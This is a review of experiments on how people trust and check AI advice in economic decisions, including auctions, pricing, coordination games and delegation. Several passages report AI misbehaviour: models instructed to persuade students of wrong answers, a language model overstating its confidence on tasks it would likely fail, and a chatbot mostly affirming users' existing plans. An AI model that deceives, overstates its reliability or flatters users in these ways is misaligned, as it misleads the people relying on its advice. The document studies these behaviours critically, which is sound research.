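Feedback reduced students' acceptance of the wrong answer from 48% to 21% when the adviser had a bad record, but raised it from 38% to 67% when the adviser had a good record. With about 50 people in each group, neither change is likely to be due to chance. The difference between the two groups that had no feedback (48% and 38%) could easily be due to chance.

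The students had learned how far to trust the adviser but not how to judge its arguments. Relying on an adviser's record is usually sensible, since one who has been right four times out of four will probably be right again. But someone who uses a model that is usually right will build up the same trust, which will make her more likely to accept its mistakes.

Conversations were far more persuasive than hints (42% versus 17% overall), but the adviser's record mattered in both. Students didn't need to build rapport with the adviser to rely on its record.

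### Noticing errors without losing trust

Students without feedback caught some errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. But those who had seen only wrong answers were no less likely to follow the adviser on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

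Even students who knew that the adviser was unreliable often followed it. In the first experiment, those whose adviser had been wrong four times rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just accepted its answer to the fifth question. They were unsure of their own answer, and the adviser had given them an argument for the other answer.

People's initial confidence also affected whether they could resist a false argument. In an unplanned analysis, Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments. Among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, the models were about 17 percentage points more successful when they argued for the truth than when they argued for a falsehood. Among people who were 50% confident, the advantage was about 1 point. Hints showed no such advantage, so the argument itself seems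 to have helped confident people spot errors.

Lay users usually ask a model because they are unsure, so they are likely to be in the group with almost no protection. Strong confidence isn't a safe guide either, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence on these deliberately difficult questions were wrong. People who reported more expertise in a subject gave more accurate first answers but were no better at resisting the adviser.

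### Human advisers were less persuasive

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants assigned an answer to defend. Everyone receiving advice got feedback. They ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of all conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of all conversations with a person.

A good record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. They often knew little about the subject, and some defended right answers with bad reasons, so people may not have given them credit for being right.

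Human advisers were also worse than GPT-5 at defending wrong answers. They succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a right answer and 33% of the time when arguing for a wrong one. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%, and the difference between those two rates narrowly missed statistical significance. People did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a wrong answer they had earlier rejected themselves.

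Users can sometimes expose a model's error by questioning it until it backs down, as some people did in the chat experiment described earlier. This may be getting harder. GPT-4.5 gave up a false position in 4.6% of conversations and GPT-5 in none, on the questions that Jones and colleagues used with both models. But both models had instructions to persuade, and a model that has simply made a mistake may back down more readily.

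### General and specific warnings

Jones and colleagues warned all their participants that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and told them to think critically about its advice. Without an unwarned group for comparison, the warning's effect is unknown. Even with the warning, nearly nine in ten students in the second experiment accepted the adviser's last answer. Chatbot companies often display a similar warning below the text box.

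A more specific warning states how accurate the adviser is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants earned money for picking out the real one, so they had a reason to be careful with or without a warning.

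The adviser's guesses came from GPT-4, which had been right on 56% of the show's transcripts. The researchers chose transcripts so that the adviser was right on one, two or three of the five that each participant read. Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time. Participants guessed first, then saw the adviser's guess and could switch. Some knew how accurate the adviser was.

Following an adviser that was only 20% accurate made participants significantly less accurate than they had been alone, unless they knew its accuracy. An adviser that was 60% accurate improved their results by a similar amount whether or not they knew its accuracy, and one whose accuracy was between those two didn't improve them in either case. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the harm from weak advisers to people expecting an AI to be better at the task than it was.

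Knowing how often an adviser is right helps a user decide whether to follow it, but not which of its answers are wrong. Ignoring the adviser is a good policy if it is right one time in five, but if it is right three times in five, the user still has to identify the wrong answers. Disclosing accuracy therefore protects people most from advisers they shouldn't be using at all.

A published accuracy score could still help someone choose between models. On Akimitsu's economics problems, the best model was about three times as accurate as the weakest, and few lay users would guess that from reading the answers. But the score might not apply to a particular user's question. Irrelevant details made the models less accurate on Akimitsu's problems, so the coffee stand owner, who mentions her irrelevant rent, should trust the model less than its published score suggests.

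Teaching people how and when models fail might help more than giving them a figure, because they could then tell which answers to check. Marcoccia and colleagues name this as a question for future research.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

In most of these experiments, each answer was clearly right or wrong. The result of a business decision tends to appear weeks later, after several other decisions have affected it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied conditions closer to these, using a naval battle game with 26 video game players.

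Two programs advised each player. They had learned the game by trial and error and were not language models. One recommended how many of five aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to send to attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected their later options. The researchers used well-trained advisers in some games and poorly trained ones in others, which let them control how common errors were while keeping the errors real.

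Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often changed the wrong thing. They failed to identify the decisions that had caused the loss and tended to blame one of the two advisers. The sample was small, and no group received immediate feedback for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that delayed feedback caused these mistakes.

The owner of the coffee stand could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she takes advice on prices from one chatbot and on advertising from another, and her profit falls the following month. She might stop using the pricing chatbot even though bad advertising advice or rainy weather caused the fall.

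### When the outcome misleads

Early feedback can make bad advice look good. If the owner of the coffee stand cuts her price on a model's advice, she earns more on the first day. The advice looks wrong only after the rival across the street matches her price. If she judged the advice after one day, she would trust the model more, and evidence from Jones and colleagues suggests that she would then be easier to mislead.

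Luck causes a similar problem. Suppose a negotiator gets a good deal 60% of the time by following one adviser and 40% of the time by following another, because the outcome also depends on the other side. After four negotiations with each, the worse adviser will have done at least as well as the better one about 41% of the time. The students in the feedback experiments also had only four results to go on, but theirs reliably showed whether the advice was right. Even so, the students in the experiment on economic policy were slow to abandon a poor adviser.

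A user also gets no feedback on advice she turns down. If the owner refuses to cut her price, she never finds out what the cut would have done. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) includes this limit in a mathematical model of an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task. The agent reports whether its chance of success is high or low, and the user sees how well it does only if she hands over the task.

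In the model by Arghal and colleagues, the agent can't be honest in equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when a task failed after a confident report, since even tasks with a high chance of success sometimes fail. The agent could then claim high confidence every time without damaging its reputation for honesty. The researchers also put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. No human users took part, and an adviser that gains nothing from being followed would not have this reason to exaggerate.

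### What could work for strategic advice

People who bid or invest their own money already have a financial reason to be right, so a bonus might add little. But that reason may be too weak to make them check the advice. In the auction described at the start, bidding too low costs the user little on average, and she rarely sees the loss. More money at stake would help only if it led her to do something useful, such as look up the payment rule and work through an example.

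Users who are told a model's accuracy don't have to wait for results. But somebody has to measure that accuracy first, using questions with known answers. This is feasible for second-price auctions, where bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. It is much harder for advice on whether to start a price war, because the right answer depends on the rival.

Feedback would be more useful if it showed what other choices would have earned. An auctioneer could publish all the bids. A user who had lost with a bid of 50 could then see that 60 would have won the item for 55. Most students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment found the best response once they could see the other players' numbers. This works less well for pricing decisions, because nobody can publish how a rival would have reacted to a price the owner never charged.

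Before risking any money, a user could also test a model on a few similar problems that have published solutions. If it gets them wrong, she learns not to rely on it. Several right answers are harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised textbook problems, as Gao and colleagues suspected of earlier models. Right answers would also make her more likely to accept the model's next answer without checking.

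## What do undetected errors cost, and when is it better simply to follow the model?

A user may do better by accepting a model's answers every time without checking them if the model is usually right and she often rejects good advice. Whether she does depends on how often the model is right, how often she adopts its right answers, and how often she replaces its wrong answers with right ones.

### When checking beats copying

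Write m for the share of the model's answers that are right, A for the user's agreement rate and R for her recovery rate. As explained earlier, her accuracy combines the right answers she adopts and the wrong ones she corrects:

user's accuracy = mA + (1 − m)R

ChatGPT-5 was right on 60% of the law-school logic questions described earlier. Students who read its explanations had an agreement rate of 89.2% and a recovery rate of 47.5%. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475, or 72.5%, the score Cohen and colleagues reported.

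A user who accepts everything scores m. Checking is therefore better when mA + (1 − m)R is greater than m, which rearranges to:

(1 − m)R > m(1 − A)

The left side is the share of answers she rescues, and the right side is the share of right answers she throws away. Solving for m gives the highest model accuracy at which checking still pays:

m < R ÷ (R + 1 − A)

For these students, that is 0.475 ÷ 0.583, or about 81%. The table shows what would happen to 100 answers if the students' two rates stayed the same while the model improved.

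| Model's right answers | Wrong answers the user corrects | Right answers she loses | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19.0 | 6.5 | 72.5 |
| 81 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 81.3 |
| 95 | 2.4 | 10.3 | 87.1 |

If the model were right 95% of the time, her checking would lower her score by about 8 points. She would judge answers as well as before, but there would be few errors to catch and many more right answers to reject by mistake.

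The threshold was much lower for the other students in the experiment. It was 42% for those who saw only the answer, 44% for those who also saw the model's probabilities, and 53% for those who read an expert's explanation. All three groups would have scored higher by copying the model.

These thresholds are rough because each group had only 20 students. From sampling error in the agreement rate alone, the 81% figure could be anywhere from about 74% to 90%.

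### What happens as models improve

The best models now get far more than 60% of such logic questions right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports the first documented case of a language model answering every question correctly on an official law-school entrance test. One perfect score doesn't prove the model never errs, but its accuracy on such questions is probably well above 81%. Ku also found that removing the reasoning models produce before answering lowered the best models' accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning. A user who picks a faster mode, which reasons less, may therefore gain more from checking the answers.

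The calculation for a 95% accurate model assumes that A and R stay the same as m rises, but they probably wouldn't. Jones and colleagues found that people who had seen an adviser get several answers right accepted more of its later answers, including wrong ones. Suppose the user's agreement rate rises to 98% and her recovery rate falls to 25%. She would then score 94.4% with the 95% accurate model, less than a point below what she would score by always following it. Recovery might also fall because the questions a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard.

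A user can raise the threshold by rejecting fewer right answers, even if she also catches fewer errors. On Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, students who saw the AI's probabilities had a threshold of 61%. The researchers' rule of accepting the AI's answer when it had a clear lead would have raised agreement from 75.8% to 95.0% and lowered recovery from 37.5% to 31.2%, for a threshold of 86%. But they calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so nobody has tested the rule on new users.

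Checking can still be worthwhile on some questions even when models improve. On Akimitsu's graduate economics problems, models that received an irrelevant passage and a request for an explanation were right only 49% of the time. A user with an agreement rate of 89% would gain from checking if she corrected slightly more than one wrong answer in ten. Many lay users couldn't do even that on problems this hard, and noticing mistakes they can't fix wouldn't raise their scores.

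Outside an exam, it can be enough to notice an error without knowing how to correct it. If the owner of the coffee stand doubts the price the model suggests, she can keep her old one while she asks somebody else, even if she doesn't know the best price.

### One expensive mistake

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the owner gets 100 pieces of advice from a model that is right 95% of the time, and rejecting a good piece of advice costs her $20. Four of the five wrong answers would also cost her $20 each if she followed them. The fifth is advice to sign a lease on a second stand that would lose $2,000.

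If she follows all the advice, she loses $2,080. If she checks all of it, with the same rates as the logic students, she rejects about ten good pieces of advice, which costs her $205. She also misses just over half of the errors, which costs her another $1,092 on average. Her total loss is about $1,297, so checking saves her nearly $800 even though she ends up with fewer right answers (87 instead of 95).

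At these rates, checking is worthwhile if the bad lease would cost her more than about $350. If she checked only her ten largest decisions, and the lease was one of them, her average loss would fall further, to about $1,150. This assumes that turning down good advice on a large decision also costs only $20, but passing up a profitable lease would cost more.

Some errors cost too little to be worth finding. In the auction described at the start, bidding 50 for an item worth 60 costs the bidder an average of 0.5 per auction. If the item's value is in dollars, spending ten minutes reading about payment rules would be worthwhile for someone who bids every day but not for someone who bids once.

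### Betting on the wrong adviser

To use the threshold, a user has to know roughly how accurate the model is. Chevrier (2025), in *Social Reputation as one of the Key Driver of AI Over-Reliance*, measured how much misjudging this can reduce earnings. In a laboratory experiment, participants bet on ChatGPT-3.5's ability to solve mathematical tasks, even when Chevrier had told them that it processed only text. They earned 67.2% less than participants who relied on another person's abilities.

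Neither experience of asking ChatGPT mathematical questions nor the difficulty of the tasks reduced this overconfidence. People relied on the model more if they thought other people trusted it, and Chevrier concludes that its reputation drove their overconfidence.

These participants lost money because they overestimated m, not because they read a wrong answer and missed the mistake. The size of the loss also depends on how the experiment paid people and how good the human alternative was. ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a similar bet on a current model might well pay off.

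### Will the model choose what I would choose?

In many economic decisions, the best choice depends on what the user wants, so accuracy isn't enough. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people can predict what a model would choose on their behalf. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions about gambles, delayed payments, games and sharing money. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user, and earned a small bonus for each prediction within 10% of the actual average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which was given no information about the user and answered without writing out any reasoning.

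| Decision | People's own average | Their prediction for the model | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens given to another participant out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the group's average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

People expected the model to choose much as they did. In eight of the nine decisions, their average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from their own average choice to the model's. In the other, the first gamble in the table, they expected the model to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet far less. The paper's measure still gives this gamble a score of 15%, similar to the others, because it uses the size of each gap but not its direction.

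People also projected their own tastes onto the model. Someone who bet 10 tokens more than average in that gamble predicted that the model would bet about 4 tokens more. People who used AI often were no better at predicting the model's choices.

A wrong prediction doesn't always cost the user money. In this prisoner's dilemma, betraying earns a player 10 more tokens whatever the partner does and costs the partner 20. A user who handed the decision to GPT-4o, expecting it to cooperate about half the time, would usually end up betraying her partner. She would earn more than by cooperating, but if she had wanted to cooperate, the model would have made the wrong choice for her. In the guessing game, the winning number was around 34, and the model's average guess was closer to it than the average person's.

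### How a better model can leave users worse off

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to study how such misjudgments affect delegation. A user faces a decision whose details she doesn't know. She can hand it to the AI without effort, put effort into learning the details, or make the choice that would be best on average. Her loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one that suits her best.

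Suppose the choice that is best on average gives her an expected loss of 1, and the AI's choices are always 2.1 away from her ideal. Her loss from delegating would be 2.1², or 4.41. But she thinks the AI is only half that far off, so she expects a loss of 1.05², or about 1.10. That is still more than 1, so she decides not to delegate.

A new version is only 1.9 away. She now expects a loss of 0.95², or about 0.90, and delegates unless learning the details would be a smaller loss. Her true loss from delegating is 3.61, but ignoring the AI would have limited it to 1. The improvement made her worse off because it led her to use a system that still wasn't good enough.

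People who project their own tastes onto the AI also delegate too much. Those with unusual tastes lose the most when they delegate, but those with very unusual tastes may avoid delegating too much, because even they can tell that the AI's choice wouldn't suit them.

Nobody in the experiment could delegate a decision, so excessive delegation is a prediction the researchers haven't tested. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a user who described her finances and her attitude to risk might get a choice closer to her own. But He and colleagues expect people's tendency to project their own tastes to outlast any particular model, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same answer.

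### Trusted advice that changed nothing

People can trust a model's advice more than a person's without acting on it any differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. About 150 of the 572 participants served as the human advisers.

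| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

Participants rated the model as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing. Yet none of the differences in donations was statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible, since the results are compatible with the model lowering donations by up to about £10 compared with no advice.

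The advice may explain why donations hardly differed. When the model suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Without a conversation, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it seems to have adapted to what the user already wanted. The researchers classified 87% of the model's conversations as affirming the user's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisers'.

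A donation has no right answer, so the participants had no error to detect. But the result is a reason not to use trust ratings to estimate the harm from bad advice. If a model's advice mostly supports what people already plan to do, they can trust it completely and still make the choice they would have made alone. They then avoid some of the model's mistakes, but the advice doesn't help them correct their own.

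### When everyone gets the same advice

The accuracy formula describes one user at a time. If 1,000 people follow a model that is right 95% of the time, an average of 50 will be wrong on each question, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, about 50 people will be wrong on every question. If everyone receives the same answers, all 1,000 will be wrong on about one question in 20 and right on the rest.

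In a strategic setting, advice can become wrong because other people receive it too. Suppose a model tells ten coffee sellers about a busy corner with no coffee stand. The advice is good for any one of them, but if all ten move there, most will wish they had stayed put. Bad advice can also become good when everyone follows it. Guessing 0 in a beauty contest usually loses against ordinary players, but it is a best response if everyone else has been told to guess 0 and does. The experiment with biased output advice showed that sellers who share an error can profit from it at their customers' expense.

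Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, checked how uniform such advice is by giving two games to ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast 100 times each. In the weakest-link game, each of four players divides 20 hours between a private project and a joint one. The private project pays 1 coin per hour. The joint project pays every player 1.6 coins for each hour contributed by the player who contributes least. Each player earns 32 coins if all four put their 20 hours into the joint project, and 20 coins if they all put in none. A player who puts in 20 hours while someone else puts in none earns nothing.

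ChatGPT recommended 0 hours in 81 of the 100 attempts and 20 hours in 11. Gemini recommended 20 hours in 95. If four people each followed a separate answer from ChatGPT, at least one of them would almost certainly put in no hours, which would leave the others with no return from the joint project. Four people following Gemini would all put in 20 hours about 81% of the time.

As in the stag hunt, the right choice depends on what the other players will do. Putting in 0 hours is the best response if a player's partners all put in nothing, but following that advice costs the player 12 coins if they all put in 20.

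A second model won't necessarily expose an error either, because an irrelevant detail may cause the same error in both. Irrelevant passages made 37 of the 38 models Akimitsu tested less accurate.

### The cost of suspecting that others use AI

Advice can affect how people treat each other even if they never see it. In their main experiment, in April 2026, Atella-Suri and Kube compared two groups of about 80 people who were not allowed to use AI. They told one group that the other players couldn't use it either, and the other group that some players might.

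Everyone played the weakest-link game and a public goods game. In the public goods game, each of four players starts with 20 tokens and can contribute any number to a common pot. Each token a player keeps is worth 1 coin to that player, and each token in the pot is worth 0.4 coins to all four players. Keeping everything is therefore the dominant strategy for someone who cares only about money, but each player earns 32 coins if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes.

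| Average choice | Others couldn't use AI | Others might use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens put into the pot | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Hours put into the joint project | 12.62 | 10.40 |

Contributions were 22% lower when others might use AI, and hours were 18% lower. (The paper gives 29% and 21% because it divides by the smaller number.) If all four players cut their contributions by 22%, each would earn about 1.3 coins less, or 5% of average earnings.

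The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers state that they use one-sided tests for their predictions, and the result for contributions (p = 0.042) might not be significant in a two-sided test. They had also predicted that hours would rise, because they thought people would expect AI to help others see the benefits of full effort.

People in the second group felt less close to the players who might use AI, and they expected the others to put fewer hours into the joint project. Most people in both groups were willing to give more when others did. Lower expectations may therefore explain much of the drop, but the researchers measured expectations after people had chosen, so they can't show that lower expectations caused it.

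The caution wasn't necessarily a mistake. Putting in fewer hours is sensible if the other players are likely to follow ChatGPT's usual recommendation, but wastes an opportunity if they are likely to follow Gemini's. The players didn't know which model anyone might use.

In a much larger experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), 3,552 participants played two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the partner's decision. Trust, fairness, cooperation and coordination all fell. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, this happened only when people knew that ChatGPT was deciding, not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI. In Atella-Suri and Kube's own experiment, the possibility that others had consulted AI was enough. This difference matters to a negotiator deciding whether to mention that she uses a chatbot. Staying silent avoids the loss of trust if people react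 only to what they know, but if suspicion is enough, she may lose some of the other side's cooperation even when she worked out her offer alone.
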